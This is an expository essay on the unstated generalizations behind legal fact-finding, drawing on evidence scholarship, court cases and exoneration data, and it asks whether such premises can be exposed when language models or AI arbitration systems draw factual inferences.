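# Exposing the hidden background generalizations in language model reasoning about facts

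## What a background generalization is

A background generalization is a belief about how things usually go that people use, mostly without stating it, to get from evidence to a conclusion about what happened. Historians, doctors and insurance assessors depend on such beliefs. Scholars of legal evidence have studied them most closely, because courts must settle disputed facts and often give reasons for their decisions.

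In a hypothetical case, someone steals a phone on a street at dusk. A witness hears a shout and sees Dan, who is 19, running from the spot. The prosecutor wants to prove that Dan took the phone.

The witness saw Dan run from the scene of the theft but did not see him take anything. To conclude that Dan may well be the thief, a juror has to add a premise of her own, something like "people who run from the scene of a theft are often the thieves". Without that premise, she has evidence only that he ran.

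The word "often" in the premise is its quantifier, the word that sets how strong a generalization is. If people who ran from thefts were always the thieves, Dan's guilt would be certain. "Usually" would make his guilt more likely than not, and "sometimes" would make it only a possibility worth looking into. The conclusion can't be stronger than the quantifier allows, but people who draw the inference rarely settle on a quantifier, even in their own heads.

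The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* distinguishes several senses in which lawyers use "evidence". It can mean what a party presents to the court, here the witness's testimony. It can also mean a fact that the testimony establishes, here that Dan ran. In a stricter sense, such a fact is evidence only if someone can reason from it to a point that matters in the case. Dan's favorite color would ordinarily fail that test. A probandum is a proposition to be proved. The ultimate probandum here is that Dan took the phone. Interim probanda are intermediate propositions, such as that the runner was Dan and that he was running to get away. The prosecutor first proves an interim probandum and then uses it to support the next step. Each step needs its own generalization, so the juror who worries only about the link between running and theft may overlook another premise,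 that witnesses usually recognize people correctly at dusk.

The direction of the generalization also matters. Anderson (1999), in *On Generalizations I*, gives two versions of the belief about flight: people who have committed a crime often flee the scene, and people who flee the scene are sometimes guilty of the crime. He accepts both, but the inference against a suspect needs the second, which has the weaker quantifier ("sometimes" rather than "often"). Suppose that in 1,000 thefts like this one, the thief runs away in 800. A shout in the street also makes other people run, away from trouble or after the thief, and some people were already running for a bus. If 2,400 innocent people run from those same 1,000 places, only 800 of the 3,200 runners, or one in four, are thieves. A juror who applies the first version as if it were the second will think the case against Dan is much stronger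 than it is.

### Where generalizations come from

Anderson, a law professor at the University of Miami, sorts generalizations by source into five categories, which he says overlap: scientific, expert, general knowledge, experience and belief. All five could turn up in Dan's trial. One scientific generalization is that people distinguish colors poorly in dim light, which bears on any description of the runner's jacket. A detective might explain why Dan had no phone on him with the expert generalization that street thieves usually pass a stolen phone to someone else within minutes. It is general knowledge that phones are easy to resell. A juror who lives nearby may know from experience that people run down that street every evening to catch a bus. Another juror may simply believe that 19-year-olds who hang about at dusk are up to no good.

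The source of a generalization doesn't determine how reliable it is, so Anderson adds a scale of reliability. At one end are well-tested and widely accepted propositions, such as those about gravity. At the other are prejudices and false stereotypes, such as the once common view that women could not be effective lawyers. Anderson illustrates the consequences of that view with *Bradwell v. Illinois*, the nineteenth-century case in which the US Supreme Court let Illinois keep women out of the legal profession and Justice Bradley wrote of the "paramount destiny" of women as wives and mothers. The belief about flight falls in between, among the intuitions that are largely untested and sometimes untestable. Anderson knew of no test said to have verified it, but he accepted it anyway and could give no basis beyond common sense.

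He calls such premises "synthetic-intuitive" generalizations, meaning that a person puts them together or intuits them from what she knows and believes. She often cannot trace where one came from.

In *Narrative and generalizations in argumentation about questions of fact*, the British legal scholar William Twining (2009) describes the stock of background beliefs as a mixture of well-founded information, anecdotes, stories, proverbs and stereotypes. People can't easily tell which of these a given belief came from. A juror's belief about people who run may come partly from a police report she once read, partly from television dramas, and partly from a cousin whose phone was stolen, but when it comes to mind in the jury room, it just feels like knowing how people behave.

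Anderson's remedy is to rewrite the premise as a context-specific generalization, one as specific to the inference as the analyst needs to appraise that inference. For Dan, it might read, "19-year-olds who run from a spot in a street at dusk, just after a shout, have often stolen something there." An analyst would be much less comfortable asserting this than the version about runners and thieves, because the shout is now part of the premise and is itself a reason to run.

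The same thing happens in a real case that Anderson works through, *Huddleston v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1988. Huddleston had sold videocassettes that he got from Leroy Wesby in April 1985. Everyone agreed that the tapes were stolen, but they disputed whether Huddleston knew it. To show that he did, the government introduced evidence about two other lots of goods from Wesby: televisions that Huddleston had helped to sell in February, and kitchen appliances that he had offered to an undercover FBI agent in May. The appliances were certainly stolen. The evidence that the televisions were stolen was thin, mainly a low price, a large quantity and no bill of sale, but the Court held that a jury could reasonably find that they were, partly because the tapes and the appliances were stolen.

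The premise that goods from a supplier of stolen goods are probably stolen sounds fine in general terms. Anderson then wrote it out for the case: a quantity of goods from a person who supplied stolen goods of other kinds on two later occasions within three months is stolen in all, most, many or some instances. He could not say which quantifier was right, and he suggested that jurors might not be able to either. Writing the premise out also revealed a problem with dates. If Huddleston had already handled stolen televisions in February, that is some reason to think he was suspicious by April. But the appliances came in May, and it is hard to see how a delivery in May could show what he knew a month earlier. The general premise has no dates in it, so a reader could agree with it without noticing this problem.

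### Rules, statistics and stories

Generalizations are easy to confuse with several other things that appear in arguments about facts, the first of which is legal rules. A legal rule sets out what counts as theft, or what a court must do about it, and stays in force however people behave, whereas a generalization describes how people behave and can be false. The law mostly leaves generalizations to whoever decides the facts. The US Federal Rules of Evidence treat evidence as relevant if it tends to make a fact more or less probable, but they don't list which facts make which others probable. The American jurist James Bradley Thayer wrote in 1898 that on this point the law "tacitly refers to logic and general experience". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that lawyers who talk this way use "logic" loosely, to mean the stock of background beliefs and the reasoning they call common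 sense.

The line between law and fact isn't perfectly clear. Unlike Thayer, John Henry Wigmore, who devised the best-known method for charting evidence, held that earlier rulings on relevance bind later judges. He relied on an 1876 New Hampshire opinion in which the judge reasoned that when courts have ruled often enough on whether one fact bears on another, their shared view acquires the authority of law. If that is right, a belief about how people behave can become a legal rule without anyone having tested it. Twining also calls the distinction between questions of law and questions of fact often unsustainable.

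A statistic about a whole population can serve as a generalization, with a percentage in place of the quantifier, as in "Half the people in this town have type A blood." A statistic about one case is evidence, just as the witness's testimony is. If a camera shows that three of the five people in the street ran when they heard the shout, that describes a single evening, and a juror still needs a belief about why people run to conclude anything about Dan.

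Stories are the hardest to distinguish from generalizations, because people seem to think in stories. A story describes particular events in order, such as Dan being short of money, seeing the phone, grabbing it and running, while a generalization covers a whole class of cases and names nobody. The two depend on each other, since the story about Dan makes sense only to a listener who already believes that people short of money sometimes steal and that thieves run. Anderson, Schum and Twining (2005), in *Necessary but dangerous*, describe generalizations as the "glue" that joins an item of evidence to a probandum, and they regard stories as a complement to step-by-step analysis. They also report a view in the literature that stories are a wonderful vehicle for "cheating" in court. This makes sense, because a listener caught up in a story doesn't stop to examine the generalizations it relies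 on. The defense can explain the same running with a different story, in which a teenager heard a shout in the dusk and got frightened.

### Language models and their stock

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers train the model on a large body of text, including books, web pages and computer code, by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions come close to what the text contains. They then train it on examples of good answers and on scores for its own answers, until it can answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models.

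Many models write out reasoning before or along with an answer, and researchers call this text the chain of thought. A model asked whether Dan took the phone might write a few paragraphs about the running, the poor light and the shout, and then give a probability. These paragraphs can affect the answer, because the model computes each new word from the text so far, including what it has written itself. They may also leave out something that influenced the answer.

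A model picks up its generalizations from patterns in its training text. If it treats running as a sign of guilt, it learned this from crime reports, court opinions, novels and, no doubt, many arguments about whether running away proves anything. Twining's description of the human stock fits this material rather well, since the text contains people's information and their stereotypes together. But a model depends mainly on what people have recorded, whereas a juror can sometimes check what she has read against what she has seen in her own street. That difference ought to worry a defendant, because people write far more about the runner who had the stolen phone in his pocket than about the one who was late for his bus.

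People already use models to judge facts. In claim checking, a user gives the model a claim and some documents and asks whether the documents support the claim. Gorer (2026) notes in *AI Arbitration* that lawyers use AI to review documents, and surveys its newest use, in arbitration, where a private decision-maker settles a dispute instead of a court. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR, 2025) opened an "AI arbitrator" to construction disputes between two parties who argue entirely on paper. Both parties must agree to use it, and they first check its summary of their submissions. According to the AAA, the system then analyzes the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with citations to the record, which a human arbitrator revises as needed and issues. The AAA expects such cases to finish 20 to 25 percent faster and cost 35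 to 45 percent less. These savings will create pressure to extend the system, and AAA-ICDR already plans to take it into other industries and higher-value claims.

This system has a narrower stock of background generalizations on top of its general one, because the association trained it on its own past construction awards. Gorer warns that if those awards consistently favored certain industry practices, the drafts may favor them too. She also doubts that human review will always catch this, since people who check a machine's recommendations tend to accept them even when they contain errors.

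Some arbitrators have used AI in their drafting with much less structure. Daily Jus' *No Delegation of Judgment* (2026) reports that on 22 April 2026 the Superior Court of Québec annulled an award because the arbitrator had not verified AI-generated legal reasoning. Court decisions and scholarly works that did not exist were central to his reasoning, according to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*. The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI, but according to Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, it required them to remain personally responsible for the reasoning and authorities behind an award.

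A bad premise about how the world works is harder to catch than an invented court decision, which anyone can expose by looking it up. Suppose a builder claims payment for extra work, and a draft award rejects the claim because the site diary doesn't mention that work. The diary exists and the draft cites it accurately. But the inference also depends on an unstated generalization, that site managers usually write down the extra work they order, and an arbitrator could check every citation without coming across it. The philosopher Alfred Sidgwick wrote in 1884 that "the work of criticizing inferences resolves itself into that of criticizing generalizations". When a language model draws the inference, can anyone identify the generalizations behind it and check them?

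## Whether every factual inference needs a generalization, and whether errors start there

Sidgwick's remark about criticizing inferences is the conclusion of an argument that evidence scholars still make:

1. Every inference from one fact to another depends on a generalization.
2. People leave most of these generalizations unstated.
3. Many of them come from beliefs that nobody has tested.
4. So anyone who wants to criticize an inference has to criticize the generalization behind it.

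Sidgwick put the first step and the conclusion into one sentence, which traced inferences to "our belief in general rules of connection between fact and fact". Anderson and colleagues quote that sentence at the head of their chapter but claim slightly less. They call generalizations "almost always necessary" and add that a critic can often show them to be the weakest points in an argument. Anderson, writing alone, allowed no exceptions: "Every inference is dependent upon a generalization." He argued that even Descartes's "I think; therefore I am" would need the premise that everyone who thinks exists.

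Anderson uses an example from his own life to support the claim that people leave their generalizations unstated. If he said that his colleague David Schum spoke with Twining last Tuesday and someone asked how he knew, he would answer that Twining told him. He would add only if pressed further that, in his experience, Twining's reports of past events are almost always accurate. If the report came from Peter Murphy, whom he knows less well, he would have to rely on the premises that law professors are responsible adults and that responsible adults usually tell the truth. His evidence in both cases is someone's word, but the premises differ, and he would not mention them unprompted. He also thinks that a person questioned this way will find it hard, and probably impossible, to recover the exact generalization she relied on, and will instead produce one that she believes justifies her conclusion.

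"Generalization" can therefore mean three different things. The needed generalization is the premise an argument needs for its evidence to support its conclusion, such as that people who run from a theft are often the thieves. The stated generalization is the one a juror gives when asked to explain her judgment. The operative generalization is the pattern her judgments follow across many cases. A juror might say that she distrusts anyone who runs, yet convict young men who ran and acquit older women who did the same. The first step of the argument concerns only needed generalizations.

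The claim that many of these beliefs are untested is plausible, but it is an impression. Anderson's main example is the belief about flight, and he doesn't estimate how many other beliefs are like it.

### Judging the individual

Particularists reject the first step on moral grounds. They hold that a court should judge a person on the facts of his own case and never on what other members of some class do. American courts have come close to this position in civil suits. Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar, examines the best-known example in *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001), a draft book chapter.

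At about one in the morning on January 6, 1941, a bus crowded Betty Smith's car off the road in Winthrop, Massachusetts, and she hit a parked car. She could describe the bus only as "a great, big, long wide affair". She sued the Rapid Transit company and showed that no other company was licensed to run buses on that route. In a civil suit she had to show only that her claim was more likely true than not. The judge still refused to let the jury consider the case, and the state's highest court agreed. The court conceded that the mathematical chances somewhat favored her, but it wanted "direct" evidence about this particular bus, which might have been a private or chartered one.

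Schauer doubts that direct evidence is more accurate. Suppose Smith had testified that she read the words "Rapid Transit" on the bus in fog and rain, without her glasses, from 300 feet away, as it drove off. The court would almost certainly have let a jury hear that, although it is much weaker than the evidence about the license. Schauer also borrows an example from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In a town where 85 of every 100 taxis are green and 15 are blue, a taxi hits a car, and a witness who gets colors right 80 percent of the time says the taxi was blue. She would call 12 of the 15 blue taxis blue, but also 17 of the 85 green ones. Of the 29 taxis she would call blue, 17 are green, so the taxi was probably green (59 percent) despite her testimony.

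Schauer also argues that nobody can avoid generalizations by relying only on direct evidence. He imagines a blind passenger in Smith's car who testifies that he heard a bus come within two feet. The passenger can know this only because, in his experience, most sounds of that kind have come from buses. Schauer thinks that seeing a bus works the same way, and that sighted people don't notice it.

The same thing happens if Dan's lawyer asks the jury to forget about runners in general and judge Dan as an individual, a shy boy who has never been in trouble. A juror who does so replaces a belief about runners with one about shy boys with clean records. The narrower class probably improves her judgment, but she is still generalizing. She could narrow it further (deciding where to stop is known as the reference class problem), but if it contains only Dan on that one evening, she has no other cases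 to learn from.

Particularists still have a complaint about fairness. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. A spectator picked at random is 50.1 percent likely to have got in without paying, yet Cohen thought it profoundly unjust to hold him liable on that figure alone, and many people agree. The puzzle, which Schauer doesn't claim to solve, is about which generalizations a court may fairly use. A court that dismissed the rodeo's case would still rely on other generalizations in every case it allowed to proceed.

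### What a general premise adds

Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" raises a problem for anyone who thinks an inference is complete once all its premises are stated. In a version set at Dan's trial, a stubborn juror accepts that Dan ran and that people who run from thefts are often the thieves, but won't conclude that Dan may well be the thief. The prosecutor asks her to accept a further premise: if he ran, and if runners are often thieves, then he may well be the thief. She accepts that too, and still won't draw the conclusion. The prosecutor can keep adding premises forever. At some point the juror has to draw the conclusion from the premises she has already accepted, and adding another premise can't replace that step.

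If people can take one step without a premise that licenses it, they may also be able to go straight from the running to the suspicion. A juror might have only a habit of suspecting people who run, and no sentence about runners in her mind, so there may be no hidden sentence to find. This doesn't refute the claim that factual inferences need generalizations, since a critic can still write down the generalization the habit depends on and ask whether it is true.

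An analyst can also easily supply the missing premise for any inference from A to B by writing "cases of A are usually cases of B", but she learns nothing if that merely repeats the inference in general form. The premise is useful when she can check it against something else. Anderson's exercise with the *Huddleston* case was useful in this way because it exposed the problem with the dates.

John Norton, a philosopher of science, agrees that evidence never supports a conclusion by itself, but he disagrees with the tradition that looks for universal rules of inductive reasoning. In "A Material Theory of Induction" (2003), he compared two inferences of the same form. One concludes that all samples of bismuth melt at 271°C because some do, and the other concludes that all samples of wax melt at 91°C because some do. Only the first is a good inference, because bismuth is a chemical element and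 samples of an element generally share their physical properties, while "wax" is a name for many different mixtures. It takes a fact about chemistry to tell the two inferences apart, since any rule about "some" and "all" would treat them the same way.

This example gives evidence scholars some support, since the fact about elements is itself a generalization with a quantifier. But Norton's licensing facts don't have to be general. Suppose a camera shows that Dan and the phone's owner were the only people in the street when the phone disappeared. The inference that Dan took it then depends mostly on that particular fact. The remaining generalizations, such as that phones don't move by themselves, are too safe to be worth criticizing. A critic would do better to ask whether the camera covered the whole street.

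Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, two American evidence scholars, argue that jurors compare whole explanations rather than move from item to item with a generalization for each step. In their account, the more plausible explanation should win a civil case, and a juror in a criminal case should convict only if she finds a plausible explanation of guilt and no plausible explanation of innocence. Someone who thinks every inference needs a generalization could reply that nobody can judge an explanation plausible without some belief about how things usually go. That seems right, but Allen and Pardo's account makes it easier to notice when jurors have overlooked an explanation. A jury might convict Dan even though all its beliefs about runners are true, because no juror considered that a boy might run because he heard a shout and got scared. An analyst could say that the generalization's quantifier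 was too strong, but correcting the error requires someone to think of the missing explanation, and examining the generalization may not bring it to mind.

Scholars who study stories in court also disagree about what should support a story. The Dutch psychologists Willem Wagenaar, Peter van Koppen and Hans Crombag proposed in *Anchored Narratives* (1993) that a court should convict only on a good story that the evidence ties to generally accepted common-sense rules, called anchors. The witness's statement that Dan ran supports the prosecution's story only because of a rule such as "witnesses usually tell the truth". If the defense challenges that rule, the prosecution has to find a safer one, perhaps that witnesses with a clear view and no grudge usually tell the truth, and provide evidence that this witness meets both conditions.

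Twining thinks the Dutch psychologists are wrong to anchor a story in generalizations. He argues that particular evidence should anchor the story and that generalizations only connect the two, because the common stock of beliefs is too unreliable to serve as an anchor. The psychologists can answer that evidence isn't enough by itself either, since a witness's statement is worthless without some reason to believe the witness. Both accounts therefore need evidence and generalizations. Twining's is still safer when evidence is thin, because a story about a jealous husband can match everything people believe about jealous husbands with hardly any evidence that this one did anything.

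### Assumptions in asylum decisions

None of this settles whether errors in fact-finding come from bad generalizations. Asylum appeals are a good place to check, because the judge often has little evidence besides the applicant's own account and must decide whether people in that situation would behave as the applicant describes.

Herlihy, Gleeson and Turner (2010), in *What Assumptions about Human Behaviour Underlie Asylum Judgments?*, studied 30 written decisions by British immigration judges. Two law firms, with their clients' consent, supplied the decisions, which dated from 2001 to 2007. Herlihy read the first 20 and marked every phrase that seemed to rest on an assumption, and Gleeson then coded the same decisions without seeing her marks. Herlihy found 309 assumptions. Gleeson missed 16 of those and found 25 others. After settling their disagreements, they coded new decisions until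 they found no new kinds of assumption, which took ten more. Those ten contained 117 assumptions, which the researchers sorted into themes.

The assumptions fell into three groups: how people and governments behave in the country the applicant fled, how a genuine applicant behaves in the asylum system, and what a truthful account sounds like. One judge found it implausible that a frightened family would go and look at something they had seen a man throw into their garden. Another expected a woman who had been raped to know when it happened, although the researchers point to a growing body of research finding that people often recall traumatic events poorly and inconsistently. The judges also contradicted one another. One thought it implausible that a fleeing family would already have their important documents packed in the car, while another wrote that part of a story stretched the imagination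 but that this was no reason to disbelieve it.

These judges relied heavily on beliefs about behavior, and at least some of the beliefs look wrong. But Herlihy and colleagues did not test whether the assumptions were true or whether any of them changed the outcome of a case. They also didn't choose the decisions at random, so their counts can't be used to estimate a rate for British judges in general. Some of the assumptions came from British policy, which required decision makers to count it against an applicant's credibility if he had passed through a safe country without claiming asylum there. A judge who reasoned that way may have been applying a rule she didn't believe.

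The researchers also report that in 2008 judges heard 10,720 appeals against refusals of asylum and allowed 2,475 of them, or 23 percent. Conditions in an applicant's home country sometimes changed between the refusal and the appeal, so even that figure doesn't measure how often officials were mistaken in the original refusals.

### Edith Thompson and the causes of wrongful conviction

A much older case is often used to show how beliefs about women can affect a trial. One night in October 1922, Edith Thompson and her husband Percy were walking home in Ilford, near London, after an evening at the theater, when her lover, Frederick Bywaters, stabbed Percy to death. Bywaters admitted the stabbing but insisted that Edith had known nothing about it. The prosecution relied on her letters to him, in which she wrote about wanting to be free of Percy and about putting ground glass in his food. The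 pathologist found no trace of glass or poison in the body. The jury convicted both Edith and Bywaters of murder, and they were hanged in January 1923.

To infer a murder plot from the letters, a juror needed to believe something like "women who write to a lover about killing their husbands usually mean it". The belief that a married woman of 28 would be the one in charge of an affair with a man of 20 could also support the inference. A juror who thought that unhappy people often put fantasies in love letters would have read the same pages differently. The trial judge did not encourage that reading when he told the jury that right-minded people would feel disgust at Edith's ideas about love and marriage. Anderson cites Twining's analysis of the case, which works through the generalizations behind a single fact, that Bywaters was carrying a knife. Bywaters worked on ships, so what the knife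 shows about his plans depends on how often men who worked on ships carried one anyway.

The critics' account of the trial is persuasive, but the jurors gave no reasons, so nobody can say which belief decided the verdict. The trial is also a single example, which scholars chose because it illustrates the point so well.

The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 147 people exonerated in the United States in 2024 and lists what contributed to each conviction. Perjury or false accusation appeared in 72 percent of the cases and official misconduct in 71 percent, most often the withholding of evidence that helped the defense. Other factors were inadequate defense lawyers (33 percent), false or misleading forensic evidence (29 percent), mistaken identification (26 percent) and false confessions (15 percent). The figures total far more than 100 percent because most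 cases had several causes. Levy's *April 29; National Registry* (2026) quotes the following year's report, which puts official misconduct at 72 percent. According to Levy's *April 14* (2026), forensic evidence contributed to 40 percent of the 97 exonerations the Registry had recorded for 2025 by early April.

The Registry has no category for bad generalizations. On a plain reading of its figures, most of these trials went wrong because someone lied or hid something, and the jurors might have reasoned well from what they heard. One of the 2025 cases that Levy reproduces closely resembles Dan's. A man in Minneapolis told police he was certain he had seen Sherman Townsend running from a house after a break-in. The people inside the house couldn't identify Townsend, and no physical evidence connected him to it, but a court convicted him in 1998. Townsend later met the witness in prison, and the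 man told him that he had committed the burglary himself and had named Townsend to confuse the police.

A defender of the evidence scholars could say that the jurors needed a generalization to believe the witness, perhaps that bystanders who are certain about what they saw are usually telling the truth. But that generalization may well be true, and Townsend's case was an exception to it. Asking where this witness had been that night would have helped Townsend more than debating bystanders in general.

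Other cases in the Registry do involve a false general belief but are labeled as something else. Nevada charged Patience Frazier with inducing an abortion by taking drugs, and she pleaded guilty to manslaughter. A specialist in addiction medicine later testified that no evidence supported the claim that anything Frazier did had caused a stillbirth. Levy's *April 14* lists hers among the forensic cases, but the error was at least partly a false belief about what causes stillbirths.

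The Registry's cases are also a skewed sample of errors. Lawyers can expose a lying witness or a hidden file years later, and a DNA test can clear someone whom a witness misidentified. But if a jury convicts an innocent woman because of what it believes about wives who write such letters, there may be nothing to discover afterward. Such errors could be common and still rarely appear in the Registry.

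Scholars have argued that generalizations are a main source of error and have given good examples, but none of these figures measures how much error they cause. Researchers would need a fair sample of cases in which they knew the truth. They would then have to reconstruct the reasoning behind each wrong decision and separate false evidence from false beliefs about what the evidence meant. The reconstruction would be the hardest part, because jurors rarely explain themselves and judges may not know what persuaded them.

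### Common sense on appeal

Judges must decide what to do about untested beliefs before such a study is done. In *R. v. Kruk* (2024), the Supreme Court of Canada considered the unrelated cases of Christopher Kruk and Edwin Tsang, whom trial judges had convicted of sexual assault. British Columbia's Court of Appeal had overturned both convictions under a new rule against "ungrounded common-sense assumptions", which made it an error of law for a judge to assume something about human behavior without support from the evidence in the case. Kruk's trial judge had thought it extremely unlikely that a woman would be mistaken about the feeling of penetration. The Court of Appeal found three assumptions in the reasons of Tsang's judge, including that a person would not abruptly drive away from someone after consensual sex.

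The Supreme Court rejected the rule and restored both convictions. Justice Martin, writing for six of the seven judges, came very close to the first step of the evidence scholars' argument when she wrote that common-sense assumptions "necessarily underlie all credibility and reliability assessments". Her examples include the idea that fleeing the scene is generally proof of concealing guilt. She lists this idea among the well-established principles of evidence, although Anderson counts it among the largely untested beliefs.

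Martin gave several reasons for not demanding proof of such beliefs. She could find no clear line between using experience to interpret evidence, which the rule allowed, and using it to add something new, which the rule forbade. The Court of Appeal itself had accepted without evidence that people who have just met are unlikely to share a drinking glass. If courts took the rule seriously, lawyers would have to question witnesses about their hygiene and their habits with strangers in bars, and sexual assault complainants about their sexual history, which Canadian law restricts for good reason. She also wanted appeal courts to defer to trial judges, who see and hear the witnesses.

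The Supreme Court of Canada did set some limits on common-sense assumptions. A trial judge who relies on a discriminatory stereotype about complainants, such as the belief that a real victim would report the assault at once, makes an error of law, which an appeal court can correct without deferring to the judge. The same applies to assumptions about accused people that conflict with the right to silence or the presumption of innocence, and the Court left room for later cases to add stereotypes rooted in other kinds of unequal treatment. If a false assumption involves no error of law, an appeal court can correct it only if the mistake is "palpable and overriding", meaning that it is obvious and affected the result.

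Justice Rowe agreed that the convictions should stand but wanted appeal courts to treat reliance on any unreasonable generalization as an error of law. He argued that trial judges are better placed to assess a witness but know no more than appeal judges about how people in general behave. This is a good answer to the argument for deference, because no one would have learned how often men drive off abruptly after consensual sex by watching Tsang testify. Richard Fowler, who represented one of the accused, adds in Canadian Lawyer's *Court restores two criminal convictions* that the Supreme Court has said elsewhere that a witness's demeanor should count for very little.

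The majority agreed that the assumption about driving away was plainly wrong. They still upheld Tsang's conviction because they concluded from the trial judge's written reasons that the error had not affected the core of her finding of guilt.

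## Ways a generalization can be wrong

A judge who rejects an assumption about behavior, such as the one about driving away after consensual sex, may think it is false, or may think a court shouldn't use it even if it is true. Anyone who audits a written generalization needs to know which objection they are making, because figures that address one may be irrelevant to the other.

Christian Dahlman, a legal scholar at Lund University in Sweden, defines a generalization as true if its conclusion is true more often in cases with a given kind of evidence than in cases at large. The cases with that kind of evidence are the reference class, and the cases in which the conclusion is true are the target class. In symbols, the generalization is true if P(H|E) > P(H), which means that the conclusion H is more probable given the evidence E than when nobody knows whether E is present.

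He illustrates this with 100 invented cases in which an eyewitness names the color of a van. It was dark in 20 of them, and 4 of those witnesses got the color wrong. The light was good in the other 80, and 1 witness got it wrong. A witness picked at random has a 5 percent chance of being mistaken, but a witness who looked in the dark has a 20 percent chance. Darkness is therefore evidence of a mistake, even though 16 of the 20 witnesses in the dark were right.

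The 20 percent figure applies only if there is no other evidence. To combine darkness with other evidence, a juror needs its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable darkness is if the witness is mistaken than if the witness is correct. Of the 5 mistaken witnesses, 4 looked in the dark (80 percent), while 16 of the 95 correct ones did (about 17 percent), so the ratio is 4.75. Suppose the witness has bad eyesight, and the juror therefore already puts the chance of a mistake at 60 percent, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 4.75 gives about 7.1 to 1, or 88 percent. This calculation assumes that the ratio is the same for people with bad eyesight as for everyone else, which may not be so.

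By Dahlman's definition, the earlier figures about Dan's street, where 800 of the 3,200 people who ran from 1,000 thefts were the thieves, are also incomplete. Whether running counts against Dan depends on how many people stayed where they were. If 9,000 innocent people were present at those thefts, a person picked at random had a one in ten chance of being a thief, and running raises this to one in four. If only 3,000 innocent people were there, the chance was already one in four, so Dan's running is not evidence against him.

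### Previous convictions

Dahlman's critical question for this first ground for rejecting a generalization is whether the generalization is true by his definition. His hard case is a defendant with a previous conviction for the same offense. He imagines 100 defendants, 70 of them guilty. Sixty of the 100 have such a conviction, and 40 of those 60 are guilty. Most defendants with a record are therefore guilty, but learning that a defendant has a record lowers the chance of guilt from 70 percent to 67 percent. Among the 40 defendants without a record, 75 percent are guilty.

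Dahlman thinks real defendants are like this, because the police look for suspects among people they already know. They show witnesses photographs of people with criminal records, and a witness sometimes picks an innocent man who resembles the culprit. Innocent people with records would then end up in court more often than other innocent people.

He also surveyed 261 judges in Sweden, where courts may treat previous convictions as evidence of guilt. Of these, 61 percent accepted the generalization that a previous conviction for the same offense makes guilt more probable, and 39 percent found it unacceptable. If Dahlman is right about the police, the majority believe something false about the defendants who come before them. His sample is invented, so it can't show whether he is right. A researcher would have to compare the share of guilty defendants who have records with the share of innocent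 defendants who do, and nobody has a reliable list of innocent defendants.

The answer also depends on what counts as "cases at large". Among all the adults in a city, those with burglary convictions probably commit more burglaries than the others. But among people charged with burglary, those with earlier convictions may be no more likely to be guilty than the rest. If the police picked a suspect because of his record, a juror who treats the record as further evidence counts it twice. If a neighbor caught him climbing out of a window, his record had nothing to do with his arrest and might be useful evidence for the jury.

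Dahlman overlooks this problem when he discusses male defendants. He accepts that being male makes a murder defendant more likely to be guilty, since men commit more than 90 percent of murders but make up only half of innocent people. However, the police don't choose innocent defendants at random. If they suspect men as readily as people with records, most innocent murder defendants will be men too, and a jury may learn very little from the defendant's sex.

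### The reference class problem

In Dahlman's example about men, someone has killed a man with a shotgun. A husband and wife who live next door accuse each other, and the gun has both their fingerprints on it. The prosecutor argues that the husband probably did it because women commit only 8 percent of homicides. Dahlman rejects this argument even if the generalization about men is true, because the generalization isn't robust, so further information could easily change the result. Men differ greatly, and a class such as men with a history of good behavior is more uniform. His critical question is whether the reference class is uniform enough.

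The reference class problem arises because any case belongs to many classes with different rates, and someone has to choose among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a variant of Betty Smith's bus case, in which one company owns 75 percent of the buses in a town. If that company runs only two of the ten buses on the street where the accident happened, the chance that the bus was theirs is 75 percent for a bus in the town and 20 percent for a bus on that street, and both figures are correct. Similarly, if the culprit and the defendant share a blood type, the strength of that evidence depends on how common the type is among possible suspects, who might be the people of one town or the passengers at an international airport.

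Dahlman's solution is for courts not to accept a generalization if someone can narrow its reference class in a way that typically changes the probability of the conclusion. This test works well against the prosecutor's 8 percent figure. A history of violence typically affects the chance that a person has killed, so the court should ask about the husband's and the wife's histories before it relies on their sex. The test also works for the buses, because the court knows that companies run different routes and can reject the 75 percent figure before anyone has counted the buses on the street.

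But almost any detail changes a probability a little, and Dahlman doesn't say how large a change should disqualify a generalization. Someone also has to know that a detail typically makes a difference, which is itself a generalization that the other side can dispute.

Narrowing the class also leaves fewer cases from which to estimate the rate. A prosecutor who looks for men over 65 with good records who owned shotguns and had quarreled with a neighbor might find three, one of whom was a killer. A fourth case would move the rate from 33 percent to either 25 or 50 percent. The class is uniform enough, but a rate this unstable isn't robust in Dahlman's own sense.

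The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two statistical proposals for choosing the class. Edward Cheng proposes that courts consider only the classes the two sides put forward and choose between them by the criteria statisticians use to compare models. James Franklin would define the class by every feature that correlates with the outcome and for which data exist. To estimate how much a drug smuggler carried, for example, a court might use smugglers who came through the same airport from the same country in the same period. Both proposals depend on data that are available in few trials.

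If a man accused of killing his wife had been having an affair, Allen and Pardo would ask how well the affair supports the prosecution's explanation that he wanted to marry his mistress, and how well it fits the defense's explanation that the couple tolerated affairs. They would not look up how many unfaithful husbands kill their wives. This avoids a misleading percentage, but a juror's view of the two explanations may still depend on which couples she has in mind.

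Dahlman's rule gives each side a task, although it doesn't solve the reference class problem. A party that relies on a broad class should have to explain why an obvious narrower class wouldn't change the answer.

### True generalizations that a court may still refuse

Dahlman's third ground is that a generalization triggers bias. His example is a shoplifting trial in which the prosecutor offers statistics showing that people of Somali origin are seven times overrepresented among convicted shoplifters. He cites Danish figures of about that size but warns that bias in the legal system could inflate them, because they count convictions.

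Suppose the generalization is true but weak, and the correct chance of guilt is 30 percent if we ignore the defendant's origin and 32 percent if we consider it. If jurors who hear about his origin estimate 50 percent, telling them causes an error of 18 percentage points, while withholding it causes an error of 2. Dahlman's critical question is whether people would overuse or overestimate the generalization, and on these figures the judge should exclude the evidence of origin. Because Dahlman considers convicting an innocent person worse than acquitting a guilty one, he thinks a smaller bias should be enough to exclude evidence against a defendant than evidence in his favor.

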